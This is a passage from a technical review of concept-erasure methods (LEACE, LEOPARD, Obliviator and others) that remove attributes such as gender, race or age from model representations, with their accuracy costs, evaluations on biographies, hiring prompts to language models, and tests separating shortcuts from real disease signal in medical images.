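Conditional removal doesn't give the groups equal rates of positive predictions. In the bank example, men's approval rate stays 16 points above women's, and a better classifier would widen the gap towards the full 20 points. Some people want parity because they think the difference in repayment reflects past discrimination, and this method doesn't correct for that.

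The outcome also continues to hint at the attribute. If someone knows only a person's outcome, they can guess the attribute with an AUC of

½ + ½ × base-rate gap.

This is 0.80 in the worked example and 0.886 for the chest X-rays. Editing the representation cannot reduce what the diagnosis itself reveals, and a representation that predicts the diagnosis well also contains much of that information. A probe given only the X-ray representations detected the tube with an AUC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE. LEACE looks more private on this test mainly because it hides information that the diagnosis would reveal anyway.

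The test can also miss leakage. After LEACE, the probe scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so the hospital might conclude that the representation revealed nothing more. But the probe given the diagnosis could still separate patients with and without a tube at 0.771, where 0.5 would mean that nothing beyond the diagnosis had leaked. He and colleagues recommend that anyone releasing representations measure leakage of the attribute separately within each outcome.

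Conditional removal protects only for the outcome the developer chose. If a recipient predicts something else, the groups' representations may differ among people who share that other outcome, and neither equalized odds nor the privacy guarantee carries over. It therefore suits a hospital that shares X-rays for one stated purpose better than it suits a data owner like the one Madras and colleagues describe, who doesn't know what the buyers will predict.

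## How thorough the removal is, and how much damage the method does

In the chest X-ray test, nonlinear probes could still detect the tube after LEACE, and nonlinear classifiers still detected collapsed lungs almost as well as before. Hiding the tube from every probe would take a more drastic edit, which would probably reduce accuracy more. Some of that loss would be unavoidable, because part of the information that predicts the outcome also reveals the attribute. A better method could avoid the rest. An experiment measures only the total loss, so separating the two parts requires either a theoretical minimum or another method that loses less accuracy.

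### The most that can survive

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) calculated how much of a representation can survive perfect removal, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. They measure information by entropy, in bits. H(X) is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a representation X, and H(X | A) is the number still needed by someone who already knows the attribute. If the edited representation Z reveals nothing about the attribute, then

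I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

Since Z contains no information about the attribute, all the information it contains about X would be new to someone who already knows the attribute. That person has only H(X | A) bits left to learn about X, so Z can contain at most H(X | A) bits about X.

Suppose a representation consists of ten independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one of them is gender. The other bits hold nine bits of information, so removing gender completely can leave at most nine. Deleting the gender bit keeps all nine.

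An attribute with two values holds at most one bit of information, so this limit never requires losing more than one bit. A representation of several hundred numbers holds far more, so by this measure perfect removal should do almost no damage.

A code can keep as much information as the limit allows and still not help predict the outcome on its own. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of men and women, where 80% of the men are surgeons and 20% are nurses, while 20% of the women are surgeons and 80% are nurses. The representation records sex and occupation. One rule gives the code 0 to male surgeons and female nurses, and 1 to everyone else. In both groups 80% of people get a 0, so the code can't be used to predict sex. It also reaches the limit, because anyone who knows a person's sex can work out their occupation from the code. But the code doesn't help someone who doesn't know the person's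 sex to predict occupation, because half the people with each code are surgeons and half are nurses.

A rule that keeps less information predicts better. It labels every man correctly and relabels enough female nurses as surgeons to make the share of surgeons the same for women as for men. This also hides sex completely, and its labels are right for 70% of the staff instead of 50%. No rule that satisfies parity can do better here, because the base rates differ by 60 percentage points. A developer who wants to preserve as much information as possible for unknown future uses may therefore choose a different edit from one who cares about a particular outcome.

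A fixed rule can reach the limit only if both groups have the same set of probabilities, as in the hospital, where each group has one occupation at 80% and one at 20%. For other cases, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assign the new representations partly at random. Their method still hides the attribute completely, but in their tests it kept less than the limit allows.

They compared it with older methods on artificial data, where they could calculate the limit. LEACE and an earlier linear method kept most of the information but left the group easy to identify. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the group but lost most of the information. The new method hid the group and reached the limit when the groups had matching distributions, which means that FaRM and KRaM themselves caused much of their information loss in that case.

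The advantage was smaller on real text. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues removed religion from OpenAI representations of online comments and had to estimate the groups' distributions from a limited sample. Their method hid religion better than FaRM and KRaM did, but all three preserved about the same amount of the original representation.

### Predicting 28 professions

The online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected are now a standard test for removal methods. Researchers use a trained language model to turn each biography into a list of numbers (768 for BERT, a 2018 model from Google), and the removal method edits these numbers. From the edited numbers, a new classifier predicts the profession and a probe tries to predict gender.

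A probe that always answers "man" is right for 53.7% of the biographies, and a classifier that always answers "professor" is right for about 30%. On unedited BERT representations, a nonlinear probe identifies gender with 99.4% accuracy, and a classifier identifies profession with about 80%.

Each strength of removal gives one point on a graph of profession accuracy against gender accuracy. With an ideal method, the line would stay flat as gender accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 53.7%. In practice profession accuracy falls too, usually fastest near the end, when the method has already removed the gender signals that are easy to separate from profession. Methods are therefore comparable only at the same gender accuracy, because any method seems to do little damage if it removes little.

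Linear removal appeared to do little damage because it deletes so little. LEACE deletes a single direction, and it lowered accuracy on BERT by only about two points. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) measured how much more a method has to delete to stop a nonlinear probe from recovering the attribute. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps some directions unchanged and discards the rest. It chooses them by comparing the whole distributions of the two groups, while LEACE compares only their averages. A stronger version of LEOPARD applies LEACE first.

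When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 directions, the probe's accuracy on gender fell to 55.9%, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 directions left, both were 54.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger also ran FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to rewrite the representations and can therefore transform the space nonlinearly as well as remove directions. Gender accuracy was 58.8% under FaRM and 56.4% under KRaM, and profession accuracy was 55.6% and 51.4%. LEOPARD with 150 directions removed more gender information and kept more profession accuracy than either, so at least 9.9 points of the profession accuracy lost under FaRM and 14.1 points of that lost under KRaM were avoidable.

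The ranking changed on another data set, which contains happy and sad tweets. The sensitive attribute was the writer's race, inferred from whether the tweet was in African American English or Standard American English. FaRM and KRaM reduced the probe's accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, close to the 50% of a random guess, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD reduced the probe's accuracy only to 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell further, to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's simplicity, because cutting out whole directions is wasteful when the model encodes the attribute nonlinearly. The damage a method does therefore depends on how the model stores the attribute.

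### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to stop nonlinear probes from recovering the attribute while losing as little useful information as possible at each stage. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures how strongly a smooth function of the representation and a smooth function of the attribute rise and fall together, combined over a very large family of such functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. It therefore also detects differences between groups whose average representations are equal, which linear probes miss.

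Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. A small neural network rewrites the representations. Its training lowers the HSIC between the new version and gender, and raises the HSIC between the new version and the original representation, so that other content survives.
2. Among functions of the new version that are uncorrelated with gender, Obliviator selects those most strongly related to the original representation. Their values become the input to the next round.

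A developer who has the outcome labels can add a term to both of Obliviator's steps that keeps the representation related to the outcome. Akbari and colleagues call this supervised erasure. It is still overall removal, because the labels affect only what Obliviator is designed to keep, whereas in conditional removal they change what the method removes.

The repetition matters because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network in one go, gender accuracy fell, then levelled off and fluctuated without reaching chance. Their experiments also showed that a probe can mislead. After one of these single-step edits, neural network probes did no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, still identified gender about 80% of the time. The neural probes did about as well once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been there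 throughout, in a form that was hard for neural probes to learn. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest accuracy from ten probes of the two types. Under this stricter test, the best of the older methods left gender accuracy on BERT biographies about 8 points above chance.

### What changes the cost

Akbari and colleagues found that the cost of removal depends on outcome labels, on the sample and on the language model.

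Outcome labels help because HSIC adds many separate signals into one total. A network trained to keep that total high may lose a weak signal that predicts the outcome. Obliviator can use the labels to identify which signal to preserve. The benefit was large when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. It was smaller for predicting professions from biographies until the last stages of removal, possibly because differences between the 28 professions make up a bigger part of the original representation. Training BERT to predict professions before the removal had a similar effect. With gender accuracy down to about 60%, a version of BERT trained this way still identified the profession about 85% of the time.

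The experiment on samples used tweets, and Obliviator removed race without using the sentiment labels. In the balanced version, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African American English. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were. The table shows sentiment accuracy before removal and after Obliviator had reduced the probe's accuracy on race to 55%.

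| Happy tweets in African American English | Before removal | After removal | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 11.3 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 |

Removal barely reduces accuracy in the first row, where race and sentiment are unrelated. In the other rows, the sample links them, so a method that learns from it removes part of the sentiment signal along with the race signal. If the test tweets had the same skew as the last row, Zhao and Gordon's minimum would limit even an otherwise perfect classifier to 70% accuracy. Obliviator ended up 12 points below that. If race and sentiment are not linked this way among the people who use the system, the minimum doesn't apply and the whole loss is unnecessary. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the measured trade-off depends heavily on how well the sample represents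 the true population.

The third factor is the language model. GPT-2, which is similar in size to BERT, gave much the same results as BERT. Two newer models, LLaMA and DeepSeek, lost less profession accuracy at the same level of removal. When Obliviator had the profession labels, Akbari and colleagues saw only mild losses on DeepSeek even as gender accuracy approached chance. They suggest that more capable models store gender and profession more separately, which makes it easier to remove one without the other.

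### Rebuilding the original

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues published a method that loses much less than Obliviator. It uses the same measure, HSIC, to make the representation more independent of gender, but protects the remaining content through the reconstruction step described in the first section. The reconstruction gets worse if the edit discards anything other than gender.

Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC is a good measure of whether information is absent but a poor measure of how much is present. Shrinking every number in a representation by the same factor doesn't change the information in it, because the scaling can be reversed, but it can reduce HSIC almost to zero. A method that maximizes HSIC may therefore favour content that suits the chosen functions over content that carries the most information. Reconstruction error is a more direct test of how much information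 is present.

The table shows results for BERT. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three are approximate values from Simai and colleagues, who used stronger probes.

| Method | Uses profession labels | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | no | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | no | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions | no | 55.9% | 65.5% |
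| Obliviator | no | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator | yes | 56% | 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | no | 56% | 74% |

In Simai and colleagues' own tests, profession accuracy was 80.5% before removal. Their method lowered it by about 6 points, while Obliviator lowered it by about 19 with the profession labels and 24 without them. On DeepSeek, their method lowered profession accuracy from 84.8% to 76.3%, with gender accuracy at about 57%. Obliviator left profession accuracy at roughly 50% to 70% there, a larger loss than Akbari and colleagues' description suggests. On LLaMA, Simai and colleagues' method lowered profession accuracy only from 83.4% to about 81%, but the probe still identified gender 63% of the time, so the smaller loss reflects weaker removal.

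Lowering a probe's accuracy by the last few points can substantially reduce accuracy on the task. When Simai and colleagues trained their network on BERT for 200 rounds, the probe's accuracy on gender was 60.4% and task accuracy, on profession, was 76.3%. After 500 rounds they were 54.7% and 72.3%, so a drop of less than 6 points for the probe came with a drop of 4 points on the task.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Simai and colleagues trained every method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. The removal held up against other types of probe, which identified gender between 54.3% and 56.8% of the time, but it was not quite complete. On two sets of tweets, a statistical test found no link between the representation and race in any sample of 1,000. In samples of 5,000, it found a link in 13 of 20 for one set and 10 of 20 for the other, so a buyer with a large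 data set might recover a little information about race.

Simai and colleagues also tested what happens when the attribute is related to the remaining content, a case that their proof excludes. They generated artificial data from three hidden numbers and a four-valued attribute, and gradually increased the attribute's dependence on one of the numbers. A probe for the attribute stayed at chance however strong the dependence was. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. These results are consistent with a method that loses little more than it has to, although the researchers did not calculate the smallest possible loss.

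### How much of the loss the professions force

Akbari and colleagues take the good results on DeepSeek as a sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". Zhao and Gordon's minimum can be used to check this, because men and women are distributed differently across the 28 professions.

With more than two possible outcomes, the base-rate gap becomes the share of one group whose profession would have to change for the two groups to match. It equals half the sum, over all professions, of the absolute difference between the men's and women's shares. If a classifier predicts each profession equally often for men and women, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least this gap, by the same argument as before.

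The studies do not report the professions of men and women directly, but Saillenfest and Lemberger give the differences between what an unconstrained classifier predicts for each group. These differences add up to 0.57, so the gap is about half that, or 0.285. This is an approximation because the classifier is wrong about a fifth of the time. The overall error is lowest when all the mistakes are about women, who are the smaller group at 46.3%. That gives an error of 0.463 × 0.285, or about 13%.

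Under parity, then, no classifier could be right more than about 87% of the time. The unedited models score between 80% and 85%, so this limit doesn't by itself force them to lose accuracy. But as the bank example showed, an imperfect classifier can still lose accuracy, by an amount that depends on how certain its predictions are.

The same figures give an upper limit on how much accuracy must be lost to reach parity. Changing 28.5% of the unconstrained classifier's predictions for women would be enough for women to receive each profession as often as men do. This would change about 13% of all predictions, so accuracy would fall from about 80% to no lower than about 67%, even if every changed prediction had been correct. The predictions would then be independent of gender. This procedure requires each person's gender, which can be predicted almost perfectly from the unedited representation.

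This crude procedure would beat FaRM, KRaM, LEOPARD with 150 directions and both versions of Obliviator on BERT. The comparison is unfair to methods that never see the profession labels, because the procedure produces only a predicted profession, which has no other use, but it is fair to the version of Obliviator that uses those labels to preserve information about profession. That version lost 19 points. Parity can account for at most 13 of them, so the method caused at least 6. Simai and colleagues lost only about 6 points, which confirms that much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. Whether their own loss was avoidable is unknown, because parity could force a loss of anywhere from zero to 13 points.

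Akbari and colleagues are therefore largely right about the losses measured so far, which vary widely between models and methods applied to the same biographies. But men and women are unevenly distributed across professions whatever the model or method, and the effect of this imbalance grows as models improve. A classifier with 95% accuracy would have to lose about 8 percentage points of accuracy to satisfy parity, however cleanly its representation separated gender from profession.

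The small loss of accuracy may also be partly due to incomplete removal. Akbari and colleagues report the parity gap as an average over the 28 professions. Summed instead, the gap fell from 0.57 to 0.41 on BERT and from 0.57 to 0.34 on DeepSeek. It would have fallen to nearly zero if the representations had carried no information about gender. With groups of equal size, the remaining gap on BERT would let someone who saw only the predicted professions guess gender correctly about 60% of the time. Zhao and Gordon's result for partial removal allows a smaller loss of accuracy in such a case.

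### Tasks that the method never saw

Most studies test a method on the same task that guided its training, but a small loss of accuracy on that task is weak evidence that the loss will be small on others. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that a method could replace each representation with a single predicted answer for the training task and score just as well on accuracy and fairness, even though the result would be useless for other tasks.

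To test this, the researchers built a benchmark, TransFair, from two data sets. The first describes 183,896 people in California, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Each method learned its representation using one task, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers then used the same representation for four other tasks, such as predicting commute time and weeks worked per year. They measured each task's similarity to the original by the share of people with the same label on both, which ranged from 86.3% for the most similar task to 54.5% for the least similar. A share of 50% would mean no relationship. The second data set contains 218,415 hospital records, with age as the sensitive attribute and a measure of serious illness as the training task.

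Pouget and colleagues tested five methods on these tasks. All five did reasonably well on tasks similar to the one used in training, and much worse on weakly related tasks. One of the methods, FARE, gave reasonable results on the weakly related tasks when the researchers trained it on them, so the methods did worse because they had thrown away information these tasks needed, not because the tasks were too hard.

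On the hospital records, some classifiers trained on the edited representations had a larger parity gap than a classifier trained on the original data. The edited representations must still have contained information about age, because complete removal would guarantee parity for any classifier trained on them. The edit probably destroyed most of the information useful for the new task but left some trace of age, which the new classifiers then relied on more heavily.

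Pouget and colleagues also trained three of the methods to preserve the original data instead of the training task. FARE became much better on tasks weakly related to the training task and worse on closely related ones. The other two methods improved only slightly, and their representations were still of little use on some tasks. Preserving everything therefore reduces performance on the task the developer knew about, and how much it helps on other tasks depends on the method.

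This criticism applies only partly to the newer methods. Simai and colleagues use reconstruction and no outcome labels, so their result on professions is closer to a test on an unseen task, although they tuned the strength of removal on part of the same data. They also tested each set of representations on only one task. The criticism applies more to Obliviator with profession labels, because its advantage over the version without them comes from having information about the intended task in advance.

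### Job applicants and language models

Sometimes nobody can measure accuracy on the task itself. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real IT résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between these groups.

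In a simple version of the task, with an instruction not to discriminate, the rates differed by less than 2 percentage points. The instruction stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences then reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 points to 11.

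Karvonen and Marks then removed race and gender from the internal representations of four of the models as they processed text. They first ran the models on a separate set of invented decisions and found the directions along which the groups' average representations differed, one for race and one for gender. At every layer and for every word, they moved the representation to the midpoint between the two groups along these directions and left the rest unchanged. This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them.

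The method also worked when the résumé revealed race indirectly, through membership of an alumni group. Models had favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing the directions that Karvonen and Marks had learned from other material prevented this, which deleting names would not have done.

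To check for damage, they gave the models MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The losses ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the choice of edit mattered as much as the choice of model. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks set the representation to zero along each direction instead of moving it to the midpoint. Gemma-2 and Mistral still worked, but the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Zero may be far from any value those models normally produce, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

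MMLU measures general ability, not whether the models choose good employees. No record exists of how well these applicants would have done the job, so the effect of removal on hiring accuracy is unknown. When two résumés differ only in the name, ignoring the name cannot lead to a worse choice, because the qualifications are the same. The edit could still have made the models worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

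Karvonen and Marks also found that, in settings without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit therefore did not make the models much more or less likely to accept applicants overall, but a model could accept 50 of 100 applicants before the edit and a different 50 afterwards. A better check would compare the models' choices with the ratings of experienced recruiters, although those ratings could also be biased.

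The losses are also small partly because the edit removes little. It shifts representations along only two directions, much like the linear methods that seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly on the biographies. Karvonen and Marks wanted to change the models' decisions, not erase every trace of race and gender, and a nonlinear probe might well recover both. That may not matter to an employer who only uses the model's answers, but it would matter to anyone who planned to pass on the internal representations.

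## Shortcut or real disease signal

When removing an attribute lowers accuracy, the size of the loss doesn't show whether the model lost a shortcut or real disease signal. Glaucoma, for example, gradually damages the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, and becomes much more common with age. *The incidence rates and prevalence of treated glaucoma in the United Kingdom* (Velez-Nandayapa, Eggenschwiler and colleagues, 2026) used UK medical records and found treated glaucoma in 0.3% of people aged 18 to 59 and 9.4% of people over 80.

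Ageing affects the same part of the eye. The layer of nerve fibres that runs across the retina to the optic nerve thins by about 0.3 micrometres a year in healthy people and 0.7 in patients with well-controlled glaucoma, according to figures in *Ocular Manifestations in Patients with Werner Syndrome*. An old, healthy eye can therefore look somewhat like a younger, diseased one.

Suppose a developer removes age from a model's representations of eye photographs, and the model becomes worse at detecting glaucoma. The model may have used signs of age as a shortcut to the diagnosis, because the older people in its data had glaucoma more often. Alternatively, glaucoma may change the image in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removed signs of the disease. This overlap is a medical example of the shared directions in the geometry above.

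### The same loss with two causes

In a hypothetical clinic, 200 of the 500 patients over 60 have glaucoma, as do 50 of the 500 younger patients. The model represents each photograph by a single number. In the shortcut case, the number is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones, whether or not they have glaucoma. In the overlap case, the number measures thinning of the nerve layer, and being over 60 and having glaucoma each add 1 to it.

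Because the representation is a single number, removing age means deleting that number, which leaves an AUC of 0.50 in both cases. The clinic then repeats the comparison on a smaller group, pairing each of the 250 glaucoma patients with a healthy patient from the same age group. Among these 500 people, age no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

| | AUC before removal, all patients | Loss, all patients | AUC before removal, pairs | Loss, pairs |
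|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Removing the sensitive attribute reduces accuracy when the clinic tests everyone, whether the cause is a shortcut or an overlap between the attribute and the real disease signal. Among the pairs, removal reduces accuracy only if the cause is an overlap.

Real eyes show some overlap between signs of age and signs of glaucoma. Tanito and Koyama (2025), in *Fundus-Derived Predicted Age Acceleration in Glaucoma Patients Using Deep Learning*, trained a network to estimate age from photographs of eyes without glaucoma. They applied it to 547 people with glaucoma and 547 without it, matched for age and sex. The network underestimated age by 1.5 years for people with glaucoma and 2.1 years for the others, so eyes with glaucoma looked about 0.6 years older. The gap was 1.3 years among people over 75.

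This effect is small. The errors in estimated age had a standard deviation of 4.5 years. If they follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.6 years would separate glaucoma patients from their matched controls with an AUC of only about 0.54.

### The matched test

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, developed a test based on this kind of pairing:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the disease from a model's representations, and measure its AUC on patients outside the training data.
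2. Find the direction from the average woman to the average man, and the direction from the average patient under 60 to the average patient of 60 or over. Remove both, retrain the classifier and measure the fall in AUC.
3. Pair each patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Repeat the removal and retraining on these pairs alone.
4. Shuffle the ages and sexes at random among the patients, and remove the directions that result. Subtract the average fall in AUC over 20 shuffles from the fall in step 3. The difference is the excess cost.
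5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 20 different random pairings and average the results.

If the attributes were only a shortcut, removing them should lower the AUC for matched patients about as much as removing shuffled attributes does, and if they overlap with the disease signal, it should lower the AUC more. The shuffled comparison is needed because deleting any two directions can lose some information. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, removing age and sex lowered the AUC for matched patients by 0.023, but removing shuffled ages and sexes lowered it by 0.024. Without the comparison, the first drop would have looked like a large overlap.

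Sharma tested three models on photographs of the retina and three on chest X-rays. One retinal dataset, PAPILA, contains 420 eyes, 87 of them with glaucoma, and its healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients. The other, ODIR-5K, contains 6,713 photographs, 316 of them labelled as glaucoma, and age is only weakly related to the diagnosis. The X-rays came from 1,496 patients with an enlarged heart and 3,033 with fluid around the lungs, and Sharma compared each group with 8,000 patients without any finding. Each row of the table gives the range across the three models.

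| Disease | Loss of AUC, all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma (PAPILA) | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | not tested |
| Glaucoma (ODIR-5K) | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Enlarged heart | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | within 0.001 of zero |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.013 to 0.022 | within 0.001 of zero | within 0.001 of zero |

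The largest losses, on PAPILA, disappeared once Sharma matched 79 pairs of eyes on age. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in these pairs, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, where age and sex alone did no better than chance. The models had therefore learned real signs of glaucoma as well as the shortcut.

Matching on age alone left a small but consistent excess loss of accuracy in four of the twelve combinations of model and disease. When Sharma also matched on sex, the excess disappeared in all four, which suggests that sex was the shortcut. Three of the four involved an enlarged heart, so with age matching alone, a reader might have concluded that an enlarged heart resembles an ageing one.

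### Checks with known answers

Finding no overlap is informative only if the test would have detected overlap that existed. Sharma checked this by altering the data so that the right answer was known.

To strengthen the shortcut, Sharma kept all the glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and chose younger healthy eyes for comparison, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, a model trained on retinal images, the loss from removal rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after age matching barely changed (0.006 and 0.005), so the test correctly excluded the effect of the added shortcut.

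To create an overlap, Sharma shifted the representations of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the disease made them look older. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the excess loss for enlarged hearts rose from zero to 0.024 in one X-ray model. For glaucoma in RETFound, it rose only from −0.001 to 0.007, although the loss for all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.125. Sharma attributes this small rise in excess loss to the classifier's ability to rebuild much of the removed signal from other, correlated directions. Another artificial overlap, in which a patient's position along the age direction determined the diagnosis, went undetected.

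Sharma also created diagnoses that depended partly on age but had no overlap with it. In three of six attempts with one model, the test falsely detected an overlap, with an excess performance drop of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats anything below 0.005 as too small to interpret.

These checks support the conclusion about chest X-rays better than the one about eyes. In the X-ray model, the artificial overlap raised the excess loss by nearly half as much as the total loss. If an overlap had caused this model's whole loss of 0.023 for enlarged hearts, the excess should have been about 0.01, but Sharma measured 0.0002. In RETFound, the excess rose by only about 8% as much as the total loss. An overlap that explained the entire loss of 0.022 on ODIR-5K would therefore produce an excess below 0.002, which the test can't distinguish from zero. The PAPILA results are noisy because there are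 only 79 pairs, and RETFound's excess loss there ranged from −0.041 to 0.006 depending on the pairing.

Matching also controls only for the variables the researcher matches on, and Sharma did not match on scanner or hospital. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. On patients matched for age and sex, its AUC was 0.76, so it seemed to rely on the fracture itself. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they added hospital variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the order.

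Sharma's test uses linear removal, which did not stop a nonlinear probe from predicting age. A small neural network predicted whether ODIR-5K patients were 60 or over from RETFound's representations with an AUC of 0.722 before removal and 0.721 after LEACE. The losses in the table therefore don't measure how much performance would drop if age were removed completely.

### Retraining with more or less of the attribute

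Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed an earlier test that does not use matching. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. By changing how this output affected training, they made the network encode age more strongly or, as in adversarial removal, more weakly. In each of 125 networks trained this way, they measured how well a probe could predict age and how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms varied with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, the unfairness comes at least partly from a shortcut.

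This relationship was weak in the original X-ray data, where patients with fluid were about three years older on average, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when Brown and colleagues dropped some patients to widen the gap to 11 years, and disappeared when they balanced the ages instead. Sharma, using X-rays from the same collection, also found an age shortcut for this condition.

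The amount of age information in a network was a poor guide to whether the network used it. Among networks from which a probe could predict age about equally well, the detection and false-alarm rates changed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

Removing the shortcut reduced accuracy in some cases but not in others. In the original data, networks that encoded age less strongly were slightly fairer but less accurate. In the biased data, removing the shortcut roughly halved the unfairness and lowered AUC only slightly. Balancing the training data improved fairness without lowering AUC, which was 0.883 compared with 0.882 originally. In a separate test on enlarged hearts, networks that encoded race less strongly were fairer, and some were as accurate as the unconstrained model.

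Brown and colleagues also found a performance gap that a shortcut probably did not cause. A model for skin conditions was much worse at detecting acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so the model could have used age as a shortcut. But changing how strongly the model encoded age had no clear effect on the gap (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest other causes, such as too few examples of how the condition looks in some groups, which removing age would not correct.

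The two tests also define a shortcut differently. Brown and colleagues define it as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and the user decides what counts as considerable. Sharma defines it as any gain that depends on the attribute predicting the diagnosis in the data. A model that gains 0.09 in AUC from age could therefore have a shortcut by Sharma's definition but not by Brown and colleagues'.

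### When age is a real risk factor

Doctors routinely and rightly consider a patient's age, so a model that does the same is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that a model should not predict breast cancer equally often in men and women, because the disease is far more common in women. If a clinic's older patients really do have glaucoma more often, removing age from a model's representation makes the model less accurate at that clinic.

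Sharma's test can't show whether using age is justified, because matching removes the association between age and disease whatever its source. In PAPILA, the association depends partly on which healthy people the data set includes, while in the UK records it reflects a real difference in risk.

A model can be more accurate overall and still give healthy older people disease scores that are too high. For Sharma, an ophthalmologist examined the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores and the ten with the lowest, without knowing the patients' ages or scores. The high-scoring patients were 15 years older on average, but their cup-to-disc ratio, a standard sign of glaucoma, was about the same (0.35 against 0.37). Poor image quality was more common among the high scorers and may explain some of the difference in scores.

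Similar errors occur with chest X-rays. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes more false alarms among older patients and more missed disease among younger ones. The rates changed by about 32% per decade of age for enlarged hearts and 18% for fluid around the lungs.

Overall AUC can hide this problem. When Sharma trained the last layers of RETFound further on PAPILA, its AUC hardly changed (0.826 before, 0.827 to 0.837 after). But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to 0.47–0.50.

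A model's hidden use of age can also lead a doctor who already takes age into account to count it twice. Suppose one in ten people of a patient's age has glaucoma, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the signs of glaucoma in the photograph triple those odds. The correct risk is then 3 in 12, or 25%. If the model's score also includes a threefold increase for apparent age, and the doctor takes the score as evidence from the eye alone, the odds become 9 to 9 and the risk appears to be 50%.

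Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with hip fractures. Combining the image model's prediction with the patient's data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on the image features and patient data together reached 0.86.

### Entering age openly

One answer is to remove age from the representation and then give it to the classifier as a separate input. Doctors can then see how much age contributes, and a hospital with a different mix of patients can adjust that contribution. *FairREAD* (2024) describes a similar design, in which a network removes demographic attributes from the image representation and adds them back in a separate step. Patients with and without a disease became harder to tell apart after the removal, and easier again after the attributes were added back.

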